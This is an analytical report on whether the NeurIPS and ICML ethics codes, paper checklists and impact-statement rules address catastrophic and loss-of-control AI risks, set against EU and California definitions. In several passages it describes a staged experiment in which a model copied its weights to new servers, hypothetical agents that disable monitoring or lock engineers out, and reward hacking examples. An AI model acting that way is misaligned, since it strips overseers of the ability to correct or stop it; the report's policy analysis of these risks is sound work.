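# Do the NeurIPS and ICML Codes of Ethics Cover Catastrophic and Loss-of-Control Risks?

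## What are these ethics codes, and what counts as a catastrophic or loss-of-control risk?

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) are two of the largest annual meetings in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data. Machine learning researchers publish their main results mostly at conferences, rather than in journals as in most sciences. Other researchers review each submission, and the organisers accept or reject it. Accepted papers enter the conference's permanent proceedings. Universities and companies give a record of such papers great weight when hiring, so researchers have good reason to do what the conferences ask of them.

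NeurIPS and ICML require authors to consider the harm their work might do, and reviewers can refer a paper for a separate ethics review if something in it concerns them. NeurIPS adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023, and ICML adapted its own guidance from that text. Much of this material covers familiar problems such as biased hiring software, leaked personal data or underpaid crowd workers. Governments and many AI researchers now also worry about harm on a different scale. They fear that an advanced system might help someone kill large numbers of people, or might itself escape human control. Whether the two conferences' rules cover these harms depends partly on what their documents contain and partly on who has to act on them.

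### The documents and the people who apply them

The central text at NeurIPS is its Code of Ethics. It covers harm during the research, for instance to participants or people whose data the authors collect, and later harm to society. In every submission, authors must also answer the paper checklist's questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact. They don't need a separate section on broader impacts, but they should consider negative ones and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors, reviewers and chairs reprints the Code and describes the form reviewers use to score papers, which includes a section for ethical concerns.

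ICML's yearly call for papers requires every paper to include an impact statement, a section at the end, outside the page limit, on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society. ICML's *Research Ethics*, a short page, gives guidance on which risks authors should look for and lists the categories under which reviewers can flag a paper. It refers readers to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion, so the wording of that Code matters at both conferences. ICML's separate instructions for reviewers also cover misconduct and the use of language models in reviewing.

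Both conferences also have documents with similar names but different purposes. Each has a code of conduct, which governs how people behave professionally; the NeurIPS one also covers plagiarism and fraud. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* sets rules for honest reviewing. It forbids collusion between authors and reviewers, fake identities, fabricated data and "prompt injection", which means planting text in a paper to manipulate a language model that reads it. None of these rules address what the research might do after publication, so a researcher could follow them all and still submit a method for designing nerve agents.

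A handful of roles matter when someone does have a worry about a paper:

- A **reviewer** reads and scores a few papers, and may raise an ethics flag, which is a request that someone examine a paper for an ethical concern.
- An **area chair** oversees the reviews of a paper, leads the discussion among the reviewers and recommends acceptance or rejection.
- An **ethics reviewer** is a volunteer who comments on flagged papers and has no power to reject them.
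- The **program chairs** run the year's reviewing and have the final say on which papers get in.

NeurIPS also has senior area chairs, who each supervise about ten area chairs. Reviewers are mostly authors themselves. ICML requires nearly every submission to supply a reviewer, with exceptions for papers whose authors lack the qualifications or already have other duties. So the first people to read a paper are other machine learning researchers with no particular training in large-scale risk, and a concern about such risk will usually come up only if one of them thinks the conference is responsible for considering it.

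### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

The most careful definitions come from outside the conferences. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, so its definition can reasonably be treated as the standard one. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. Loss-of-control scenarios vary in severity, and experts disagree about the risk. Some researchers regard human extinction as a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring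 will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues also say such a scenario would require three things. A system would need capabilities that could undermine human control, such as evading oversight or carrying out long plans. It would need a propensity to use them that way. And people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing and permission to run code. This matters for a research ethics code because a single paper usually concerns only one of the three. A training method that makes AI agents better at long-term planning improves capability but doesn't determine propensity or deployment, so it is hard to tell from a paper on that method alone whether it bears on loss of control.

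Sources differ on whether to include gradual loss of control. Bengio and colleagues analyze only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They separate it from a "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. A later research agenda, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), uses almost the same core definition, including the criterion that there is "no clear path to regaining control". But it also covers gradual loss of control, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

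European regulators define loss of control more loosely. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for developers of the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible origins, including misalignment with human intent, self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour. The definition does not require the loss to be lasting. Difficulty of reversal appears elsewhere in the text, as one of several features that contribute to a "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Code specifies four systemic risks: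 loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

For a number one has to go to California, which enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. The unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, has a definition of catastrophic risk with two parts. The first is size: the risk must be that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The second is conduct. In that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

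- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A hospital system that gave 60 patients the wrong dose through a plain error would probably fall outside this definition, despite the number of victims. The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from sources other than an AI model. It applies only to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Loss of control appears again, undefined, in a list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. The threshold there is much lower, at a single death or bodily injury.

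These texts can classify the same incident differently. Suppose an AI agent disables the software that monitors it and keeps placing orders from a company's account for a day before engineers cut it off. Nobody is harmed and the losses are modest. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition this is not loss of control, because the engineers regained control easily. Under the European wording it arguably is, because nobody could reliably shut the model down for a day. Under California's wording the agent has evaded its user's control, but the damage is far below the catastrophic threshold. The stricter sense, in which control is hard or impossible to regain, seems better for research ethics. If every program that behaved in unintended ways counted, loss of control would be an issue in almost any paper on robots or software agents, and the term would no longer be very informative. Lesser episodes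 may still be evidence that the larger risk is real.

Conferences could not simply copy the legal definitions. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who drafted the chapter wrote that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would come under its obligations, whereas NeurIPS and ICML take submissions from anyone. The legal thresholds also apply to finished models, but many conference papers present general-purpose methods, such as training algorithms, whose consequences depend on what other people later build.

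Catastrophic risk and loss of control overlap, but "catastrophic" describes the size of a harm, while "loss of control" describes how a harm comes about. Harm can also come about through misuse or accident, and either can be catastrophic. California's threshold of 50 casualties is low compared with the mass deaths or human extinction that "catastrophic" often suggests.

In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm, and the system follows their instructions. The standard example is someone who uses a chatbot's advice to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

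An accident can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a medical chatbot might give a wrong answer that leads to a patient getting the wrong treatment, but the operator can correct the system or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.

Loss of control would look more like a model that copies itself to servers its developer cannot reach and keeps pursuing a goal nobody gave it after the developer has tried to switch it off. Something like the copying step happened in a laboratory experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, in which a model that had the opportunity copied code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. The experimenters had presented the weights to the model as its own. Because the setting was staged, the experiment is evidence about a capability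 and falls well short of an actual loss of control.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap, because someone could deliberately design or instruct a system to undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues treat misalignment, a system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers or users, as the more common concern. A code that dealt only with misuse would cover the deliberate cases but not misalignment.

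### What it means for a code to cover a risk

Saying that a code "covers" a risk can mean different things. The plainest meaning is that the code's working provisions name the risk, using "loss of control", "catastrophic", "extinction" or an ordinary equivalent such as AI systems that escape human oversight. A link in a reading list doesn't count, because nobody has to follow it.

A text can also cover a risk without naming it, if the ordinary meaning of its general words extends that far. Catastrophic risk is easier to cover this way than loss of control. Catastrophe is a matter of size, so a rule about research that could kill people applies to a million deaths as much as to one, and broad language about serious harm tends to cover catastrophe even if no one intended it to. Loss of control can begin before anyone is harmed, and a rule about harmful uses of a technology doesn't easily apply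 to a system that no one is using.

The remaining test is whether anyone has to act on the risk. An author may have to answer a question about it, a reviewer may have to tick a box for it, or a chair may have to send the paper to someone else. It matters whether the instruction is a duty or only a permission, because a busy reviewer can ignore a permission without consequence.

The EU's Code of Practice passes all three tests, in separate places. An appendix lists "risks to safety" as a broad type of risk, which on any sensible reading would include loss of control, and later mentions loss of control by name. The main text, by Samwald and colleagues, commits companies that sign to identifying each specified risk, writing scenarios for it, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable. Without that commitment, the appendix would still name the risk, but nobody would have to look for it.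 Similarly, the legislative finding that opens Senate Bill 53 mentions loss of control as a concern but obliges no one to do anything. Later, the statute requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Even if no document mentions runaway AI, a reviewer whose form has a box for general safety could still use it to raise that concern, but only if they think of it.

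## Which harms does the NeurIPS Code of Ethics list?

In the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, catastrophe and loss of control would belong mostly in the part on later harm to society. The rules for the research itself are worded much more firmly.

### Harms during the research

In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS requires authors to compensate research participants appropriately and to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where they work. Studies with human participants must go through the review process at the authors' institution, or an informal equivalent if no formal one exists. Authors should keep personally identifiable information to a minimum and ask for consent or explain why they couldn't. They should also respect licences, assess how well a dataset represents the intended population, and stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except for audits.

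Many of these rules are easy to check. For example, a reviewer can ask what the crowdworkers earned. But the rules protect only participants and the people in the data. Biology laboratories have containment rules for the organisms they study, and the Code has no equivalent for the systems that machine learning researchers build. If a model escaped its test environment during an experiment, the researchers would have broken none of these rules unless the escape harmed participants or compromised personal data.

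### The eight societal headings

On harm after publication, NeurIPS asks authors to communicate the "known or anticipated consequences" of their research, and it lists eight areas of particular concern.

| Heading | Harms it covers | What NeurIPS asks or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Injury or death through direct application, side effects or misuse | Authors should consider foreseeable cases; NeurIPS refuses work that aims mainly at deadlier weapons |
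| Security | Security vulnerabilities and serious accidents after deployment | Authors should consider the risk and, if there is one, recommend or build protections |
| Discrimination | Exclusion or worse treatment, for instance in health care, education or credit | Authors should consider it |
| Surveillance | Bulk monitoring; prediction of traits such as race or sexuality | Authors should consult local law first; nobody should use surveillance to predict such traits or endanger anyone's well-being |
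| Deception and harassment | Theft, fraud, hate speech, impersonation of public figures, political interference | Authors should communicate whether their approach could help with these |
| Environment | Fossil fuel extraction, higher consumption, greenhouse gases | Authors should consider it |
| Human rights | Illegal activity; denial of rights such as privacy, health and liberty | NeurIPS prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity and strongly discourages work that could deny people their rights |
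| Bias and fairness | Bias in models or datasets against people of a certain gender, race or other protected characteristic | Authors should consider suspected biases and inspect for them |

The code asks authors to consider some harms, which need not leave any record, and to communicate others, which puts at least a sentence in the paper. Under the security heading, authors who find a risk should also act on it. Outright prohibitions are rare. The word "must", which governs crowdworkers' pay, doesn't appear under any of the eight headings. So NeurIPS requires authors to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage but only asks them to consider whether their technology could kill people. This probably reflects what a conference can verify more than what its organisers think serious, since wages are easier to check than predictions of future deaths.

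The weapons clause is the only place where NeurIPS rejects research because of the danger to life, and it is narrow. It applies only when making weapons systems more lethal is the "primary goal" of the research, so a better method for tracking moving objects is allowed even if an army is the most likely customer. It also covers only lethality. A chatbot that helps a novice make a known nerve agent increases the number of people who could make it, which is much of the worry about AI and mass-casualty weapons, but it doesn't make the agent deadlier. The clause also doesn't cover a change that makes an armed drone harder to recall without making it more lethal, although that is a clear loss-of-control hazard. In a note to reviewers elsewhere in the handbook, NeurIPS gives a paper on increasing the lethality of autonomous weapons as an example of a clear violation. There too the objection is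 to the lethality, and the autonomy seems incidental.

Under the human rights heading, NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of any research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity", whatever the author's purpose. International treaties outlaw chemical and biological weapons, so this ban arguably covers the nerve-agent chatbot, which the weapons clause doesn't cover. Taken literally, the ban would also stop a lot of ordinary security research, because a published method of breaking into a system can help criminals. But NeurIPS accepts such papers, since it asks authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's procedures for responsible disclosure. The ban must therefore be narrower than its wording, and authors can't tell from the text how far it extends. It is also of little use for loss of control, because a method that makes AI agents more capable, and so might one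 day help one of them evade its operator, doesn't facilitate illegal activity in any ordinary sense.

After its eight headings, the NeurIPS Code of Ethics lists measures that authors can take against harm, such as documenting models, attaching licences and storing sensitive data securely. The measure closest to catastrophic risk is to release models that have a high risk of misuse or dual use with safeguards that "allow for controlled use", for example a code of conduct that users must accept before they get access. The list doesn't include withholding a dangerous model altogether. Another measure, which conflicts with restricting access, is for authors who release something to make code and weights accessible so that outsiders can audit them.

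### What the Code leaves out

The Code does not contain the words "catastrophe", "extinction", "existential" or "misalignment", or the phrase "loss of control". "Control" occurs only in the phrase "controlled use", where it means control over the people who use a model. "Autonomy" occurs only as "bodily autonomy", among the human rights that may prevent an author from complying with local law. The closest match for "alignment" is in the title of a paper on AI and climate change, listed under further reading. The Code also does not mention human oversight or the ability to switch a system off, although NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) had included the ability to deactivate misbehaving systems under a principle of "Governable AI".

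That leaves the reading list, where the entry for safety is an overview from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In its introduction, CSET describes AI safety as research into the causes of unintended behaviour in machine learning systems, and sorts the problems into three categories:

- **Robustness** means that a system stays within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings.
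- **Assurance** means that human operators can analyse and understand the system easily.
- **Specification** means that the system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions.

The introduction doesn't mention loss of control, though the definition of assurance could have included it. An earlier taxonomy by Ortega and Maini (2018) uses the same three labels, but *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) summarises their version of assurance as including control over a system as well as understanding of it. It says one assurance question is whether people can turn an agent off "easily and safely" when there is a problem. CSET's definition includes understanding a system but not being able to turn it off.

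Specification is closer to this report's subject. Rudner and Toner (2021), in the companion brief *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what a designer wants (the ideal specification), the objective the designer writes down (the design specification), and what the system does (the revealed specification). Designers usually have to write down a simplified proxy for what they want, and a system can score well on the proxy in ways nobody wanted. In one of the brief's examples, a boat in a racing video game learned to earn points by circling endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. In another, an Amazon hiring tool learned to give high ratings to people who resembled past recruits, and so marked down CVs with language that suggested the applicant was a woman.

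Much of the concern about loss of control starts with misspecification, because a capable system with the wrong objective might have reason to resist correction. Rudner and Toner present misspecification only as a source of unintended harm, which is unlikely to be serious while systems do narrow jobs but becomes more likely to be serious as they advance. They don't argue that a system might resist correction, and none of their examples involves one that prevents people from stopping it. An author who read the whole series would learn something relevant, but reading it isn't required.

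### How far the general words stretch

Someone who wants to read these risks into the Code's general words has decent material to work with.

The Code covers catastrophe more clearly than loss of control. Under the safety heading, NeurIPS asks about situations in which a technology can be used to "harm, injure or kill people", and sets no upper limit on how many. The natural reading therefore includes catastrophic misuse that causes mass deaths. A catastrophe that destroyed only property, such as a billion dollars' worth of damage to a power grid, fits the safety heading less well, but "serious accidents" under security would cover at least the unintended cases.

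It is harder to tell whether the code covers loss of control, and much depends on the words "side effects". The safety sentence is awkward because it lists side effects among the ways people's technology "can be used to" cause harm, and nobody uses a thing in order to produce a side effect. If the sentence covered only deliberate harm, "potential misuse" would have been enough, so "side effects" must cover unintended harm. The phrase has also been used as a technical term in AI safety. Sodhani (2018) describes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, as a study of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour in AI systems. Avoiding negative side effects is one of its problems, and another is reward hacking, in which a system finds an unwanted way to score well. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* gives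 the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt for ever.

The security heading gives an even stronger basis for including loss-of-control risks. Under it, NeurIPS asks whether applications could "cause serious accidents when deployed in real world environments", which includes accidents that happen without a user doing anything wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act, follows the older safety literature in counting as accidents cases where a system's objective doesn't match human intent, and cases where people can't reliably evaluate what a system does over a long task. A reader who uses the word this way could take "serious accidents" to clearly include an agent that pursues the wrong objective out of its overseers' sight. This is also the heading under which NeurIPS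 says an author who finds a risk should take concrete steps against it.

Most authors don't have that vocabulary. Their sense of "accident" is probably closer to the one in *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), which describes fragile machine learning tools that fail unpredictably and cripple the cars, power plants or hospitals that depend on them. Those accidents could be very large, but they happen because a tool fails to do its job, whereas an AI system that evades its operators may be performing well. A smaller difficulty is that the code tells authors to recommend or build protections against "such security risks", which a literal-minded author could take to exclude accidents.

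Under two other headings, deception and human rights, NeurIPS asks what a piece of work "could be used" to do, which assumes that someone is using it. Both subjects are relevant to advanced AI. Deception is among the behaviours that worry people, and a system that took power from people would deny them liberty and security, which are both among the human rights listed. But the harms listed for deception, such as fraud and harassment, have little to do with a model that misleads the engineers testing it.

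A better argument for including loss of control, and probably the strongest textual one, is based on the sentence that introduces the headings. Under that sentence, authors should communicate the known or anticipated consequences of their research, and the eight areas are only those "of particular concern". This covers an author who anticipates that a method will make AI systems harder to control, even if that consequence fits none of the headings. The argument's weakness is that it depends entirely on what the author anticipates.

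Three expressions in the Code limit all of this: "foreseeable", "their technology" and "deployed".

An event doesn't have to be likely to be foreseeable. A house fire is foreseeable, which is why people insure against it. Human extinction, or an AI system that nobody can stop, could likewise be foreseeable even if it is improbable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide that takes such risks seriously, notes that existential risk from AI is mainly a future concern and that many people think it improbable, with some estimates in the single digits over the next century. But researchers have been writing about loss of control for some time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the predecessor of the 2026 edition, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. It would be odd for researchers to make a risk a research priority and also call it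 too speculative to foresee.

However, the foresight has to concern the author's own work, and this probably excludes more than either of the other two limits. The safety sentence is about foreseeable situations involving "their technology", and an author can know that AI might one day escape control without knowing that a particular algorithm would contribute. A typical paper supplies at most a little of the capability that loss of control would require. NeurIPS remarked in its 2023 guidelines for reviewers that real-world impact often comes from the combined progress of many papers, which makes it hard to attribute to any one of them.

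The word "deployed" matters less, because it limits only the security heading. A model that copied itself out of a company's servers during pre-release testing would not have caused an accident "when deployed", though one could argue that a company's internal use of a model is already a deployment. The safety heading has no such condition, so it would apply if people got hurt. If nobody did, neither heading would clearly apply. An author could therefore comply with all eight headings and still leave out a warning sign, such as an agent that disables its monitoring and runs unsupervised for a week without injuring anyone.

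### Checklist questions 9 to 11

Few authors are likely to interpret the Code this closely. They encounter it through the paper checklist, which is part of the official submission template that NeurIPS (2026) supplies. NeurIPS directs authors to that template in its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) and rejects papers without the checklist before review. For each question, authors answer yes, no or not applicable and add a justification of a sentence or two. Reviewers see the answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final checklist with the paper. A "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

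NeurIPS also has a web page of checklist guidelines. A copy printed in April 2026 contains the same tests as the template, in slightly looser wording.

Question 9 is whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the Code of Ethics. How strict this requirement is depends on the Code's wording. Where the Code only requires authors to consider something, they conform by considering it, and a "yes" doesn't show a reviewer what they considered. In the template, NeurIPS defines "not applicable" to mean that the authors haven't reviewed the Code.

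The link in question 9 leads to a standalone copy of the Code that differs slightly from the handbook version. The safety and security passages are identical, but the handbook has an extra paragraph on penalties. That paragraph allows NeurIPS to revoke a paper's publication status or inform the authors' institutions, and to investigate even after publication. In the standalone copy, NeurIPS reserves only the right to reject the presentation of work that violates the Code.

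Question 10, on broader impacts, is the most relevant here. Authors say whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. NeurIPS's examples of negative effects are disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions about particular groups, and privacy and security problems. None of them is a physical injury or death, so an author guided by these examples will not consider harm on the scale of a catastrophe.

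The guidance then asks authors to consider three kinds of harm:

- harm when people use the technology as intended and it works correctly;
- harm when people use it as intended but it gives incorrect results;
- harm from misuse, intentional or not.

A system that pursues an unintended goal has no obvious place in the list. For example, an AI agent told to keep a company's website running might learn that it does better when engineers can't interrupt it, and so block their access. Nobody has misused the agent. Whether it is working correctly depends on which of Rudner and Toner's specifications is used, because it satisfies the objective its designers wrote down but violates the one they meant. "Incorrect results" is probably the best fit, but the phrase suggests a wrong diagnosis or a misread road sign, while this agent's results may look excellent because the website stays up.

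*Risk Areas*, an online summary of a report on AI safety and security, divides risks into misuse, mistakes (the system causes harm without realising it), misalignment (the system does something it knows its developer didn't intend), and harm that comes from many systems interacting, with no single one at fault. The checklist has obvious places for misuse and mistakes, but misalignment has to go under one of those two.

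Even a conscientious author might struggle to answer a question about unintended goals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals, if any, today's most advanced systems have, so in practice alignment research studies whether systems behave as intended. An author can report odd behaviour in an experiment, but often no one can tell what goal the system was pursuing.

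NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, so under question 10 it asks authors to point out a negative application only if there is a "direct path" to it. For example, authors whose paper improves the quality of generative models may legitimately point out that people could use them to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) for disinformation. They don't need to mention that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train deepfake models faster.

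In the template, authors have a duty to point out a direct path if there "is" one, while on the web page NeurIPS asks them to do so if they "see" one. An author who never looked for one would comply with the page's wording but perhaps not with the template's.

The exemption for generic algorithms is sensible, because without it every optimisation paper would repeat the same paragraph about the possible uses of neural networks, and readers would soon skip it. But the exemption is poorly suited to loss of control. The advances that might contribute to an uncontrollable system, such as cheaper training, longer planning or better use of software tools, are mostly general-purpose methods. Each author can truthfully say that the path from their paper to the harm is long and depends on other people's work. The direct path must also lead to a "negative application", and a system that escapes control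 isn't an application that anyone chose.

Three examples show where the line might fall. A new optimiser is exempt, whatever people later train with it. A technique that teaches a model to hide its plans from monitoring software clearly has a direct path to harm, although its developers would probably describe the danger as misuse by hackers. A training method that lets software agents work for days without human input falls in between. It is more specific than an optimiser, and it makes oversight harder almost by design. Yet no particular bad application follows from it, so an author could cite the text to defend leaving out loss of control. An author could also choose to discuss it, because the exemption only removes the need to mention remote harms.

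Under question 10, NeurIPS suggests ways to reduce harm, including gated release, monitoring for misuse, and mechanisms to monitor "how a system learns from feedback over time". The last of these is relevant to loss of control, and it is the only item in the three questions about monitoring the system rather than its users. It is optional and comes up only after an author has identified a negative impact.

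**Question 11** is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS gives pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets as examples, and suggests usage guidelines, access restrictions and safety filters as safeguards. These could help against catastrophic misuse, since a filter might stop a language model from giving instructions for a weapon. NeurIPS recognises that providing effective safeguards is difficult and asks only for a best effort. An author whose model nobody is likely to misuse can answer "not applicable", even if the model worked around its own restrictions in tests.

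## Which harms does ICML's guidance list?

ICML has authors write a short impact statement in prose, which in many cases they can copy ready-made, whereas NeurIPS has them answer set questions. ICML's list of harms is shorter than the one in the NeurIPS Code and has no heading for safety.

### The impact statement

ICML names no particular harms for the impact statement to discuss. Its 2026 call for papers says that the statement must cover the work's "potential broader impact" and go beside the acknowledgements, before the references. The statement doesn't count toward the page limit and has no minimum length. For tips, ICML refers authors to a post from NeurIPS 2020.

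ICML's separate author instructions add nothing to this rule and refer readers back to the call. In the instructions, ICML tells authors they will have to confirm compliance with the code of conduct, but it mentions no similar confirmation for research ethics, such as the one in NeurIPS's checklist.

Many papers can satisfy the rule with two sentences that ICML supplies. The authors say that their work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML lets authors use this text verbatim when the consequences are "well established when advancing the field of machine learning".

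A paper on a training method that lets software agents work for days without human input must include an impact statement, but whether its authors can use the ready-made one depends on what "well established" means. If it means widely known, they can, because informed readers already know that more capable agents might replace workers, help criminals or become harder to control. If it means settled, the ready-made statement doesn't cover loss of control, because experts still disagree about whether it will happen. "Widely known" is probably the better reading, since the ready-made statement is obviously meant to spare readers the same paragraph in paper after paper. On that reading, the authors can meet the requirement without mentioning loss of control.

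A more useful impact statement might report how long the agents ran between human checks, whether they stopped when interrupted, and what monitoring a company would need before using them. ICML encourages authors to consider whether anything deserves further discussion, and warns that their statement "will be apparent" if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

That warning matters in 2026 because ICML now publishes the originally submitted version of every accepted paper, along with the reviews and the authors' replies. ICML doesn't let authors upload a revised paper while they are answering reviewers. A team that pasted the ready-made text and whose paper was then flagged for ethics could replace it with something better in the final version, but anyone could still read the original.

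The ready-made text would be much harder to defend if the experiments had revealed a problem, such as some of the agents switching off a monitoring tool because it slowed them down. That finding would be about this particular method, so it could not reasonably be called a well-established consequence of advancing the field.

ICML also asks reviewers a broader question than it asks authors. On the review form, it asks whether the authors have "adequately discussed" the limitations and potential negative societal impact of their work, with no exception for well-established consequences. A reviewer could therefore decide that the sentences ICML offers authors are inadequate, and that judgment could affect the score. According to ICML's descriptions, a paper that earns either of the top two scores has no unaddressed ethical considerations, and unaddressed ones are among the examples of what might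 earn the lowest. The descriptions of the two middle scores, weak accept and weak reject, don't mention ethics. ICML also tells reviewers to reward authors for being frank about negative impact, which should reassure authors who fear that raising loss of control will count against them.

ICML doesn't require an impact statement for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint about what the field should do, because the paper itself should explain the impact. This makes sense for a paper that argues about AI risk, but less so for one that urges researchers to build agents that choose their own goals, since its author may explain mainly the benefits. The danger of such agents might still come up, because every position paper must have a section that answers at least one credible opposing view.

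### The six flagging categories

On its *Research Ethics* page, ICML lists six categories for flagging papers and illustrates what it has in mind for each.

| Category | ICML's illustration | What ICML expects |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | Hiring algorithms | Authors should acknowledge the risk and, ideally, analyse it as far as is feasible |
| Inappropriate potential applications and impact | Applications with a direct connection to human rights, such as weapons | Authors should discuss the risks thoughtfully and may suggest ways to reduce them |
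| Responsible research practice | Research on human subjects | Authors should show that they followed their institution's approval procedure or were exempt |
| Privacy and security | Data that includes personally identifiable information | Authors should make reasonable efforts to keep individuals from being identifiable in the results |
| Legal compliance | Copyrighted training data; practices that the EU AI Act bans | Authors should show, where appropriate, that they followed local law |
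| Research integrity | Plagiarism, fraud, collusion, prompt injection | These cases skip ethics review and go straight to the program chairs |

ICML's guidance page doesn't contain the words "catastrophe", "misuse", "accident", "death" or "control". "Safety" appears once, in a note that the EU's ban on reading people's emotions at work has an exception for "medical or safety reasons". ICML's call for papers lists safety among the research topics it welcomes, but the guidance doesn't name it as a reason to question a paper. NeurIPS, by contrast, has a heading under which authors should consider injury and death.

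ICML says that authors who use datasets containing copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. Copyright is the only issue on the page that ICML assigns to that statement by name, so an author whose model tried to avoid being shut down has to work out from general principles what to write and where.

A loss-of-control concern fits best under "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact". An application needs someone to apply the technology, but an impact can follow from a system's own behaviour, so a reviewer could fairly describe an agent that evades its operators as a potential impact of the method that produced it. The word "potential" also covers harm that hasn't happened yet.

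ICML's illustration, however, suggests a narrower reading, because it concerns only papers about applications with a direct connection to human rights. A paper on a training method isn't about an application in that sense. A reviewer who took the illustration as typical would think of guided missiles or facial recognition, and might not connect the category with an agent that keeps running after its owner tells it to stop.

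Catastrophic misuse fits the same category much more easily, since ICML gives weapons as an example. But ICML asks less of authors here than NeurIPS does. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, while ICML asks weapons researchers for a thoughtful discussion of the risks and lets them choose whether to suggest ways to reduce them. A paper on a deadlier drone could in principle meet that standard. The program chairs could still reject it, because they can turn down papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

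Some loss-of-control problems would fit other categories, though less well. An engineer would call an agent that gets around access restrictions a security problem, but ICML mentions only personal data under "Privacy and Security". "Responsible Research Practice" includes "research ethics" among its examples, which is broad enough for a complaint that researchers let a self-copying model run on a machine with an open internet connection. That complaint would be about how they ran the experiment, so it wouldn't apply if they contained the experiment carefully but published instructions for making such a model.

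Reviewers can raise concerns outside the listed categories. ICML's review form adds a seventh box, "Other", and presents all seven as areas of expertise that the ethics reviewer might need. Reviewers can tick several and explain the concern in their own words, so a reviewer worried about loss of control doesn't have to prove that the concern fits a listed category. But for guidance on when to flag a paper, ICML sends reviewers back to the *Research Ethics* page, which includes a sentence that excuses authors from some kinds of risk.

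### The exemption for general-purpose methods

ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss risks "directly associated" with their methods, application or data. It adds that some risks may fall outside the reasonable scope of the research, particularly those "arising from general-purpose methods being applied in unforeseeable or speculative ways". Authors need not address these risks "comprehensively".

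Like the NeurIPS exemption for generic algorithms, this sentence means that authors don't have to list everything people might do with their methods. Whether they can also leave out loss of control depends on the words "speculative" and "applied".

"Speculative" might mean that something hasn't happened. Loss of control in the strict sense would then be speculative, but so would every new kind of disaster until it happened, and authors would only have to discuss harms that have already occurred. If "speculative" means based on guesswork, the case for applying it to loss of control is weaker than it used to be, because the staged self-copying experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe is evidence that one step in a loss-of-control scenario is possible. "Speculative" could also mean improbable. Experts disagree about how probable loss of control is, so an author could defend calling it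 speculative or not.

In ICML's sentence, "speculative" describes how someone applies a method, not the harm that follows. An application can be foreseeable even if its harm is uncertain. For example, if a researcher publishes a method for training agents to work for days on their own, other people will use it to train such agents. That application is neither unforeseeable nor speculative, because it is the purpose of the paper. Whether those agents would ever become impossible to stop remains uncertain.

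So loss of control is more a possible result of applying a method exactly as its inventor intended than a way of applying it. Taken literally, the phrase about speculative applications fits far-fetched misuse much better, such as a terrorist adapting a photo-sorting algorithm. It exempts loss of control only where the application is itself far-fetched, for example if a new optimiser would contribute to a dangerous agent only after many later inventions.

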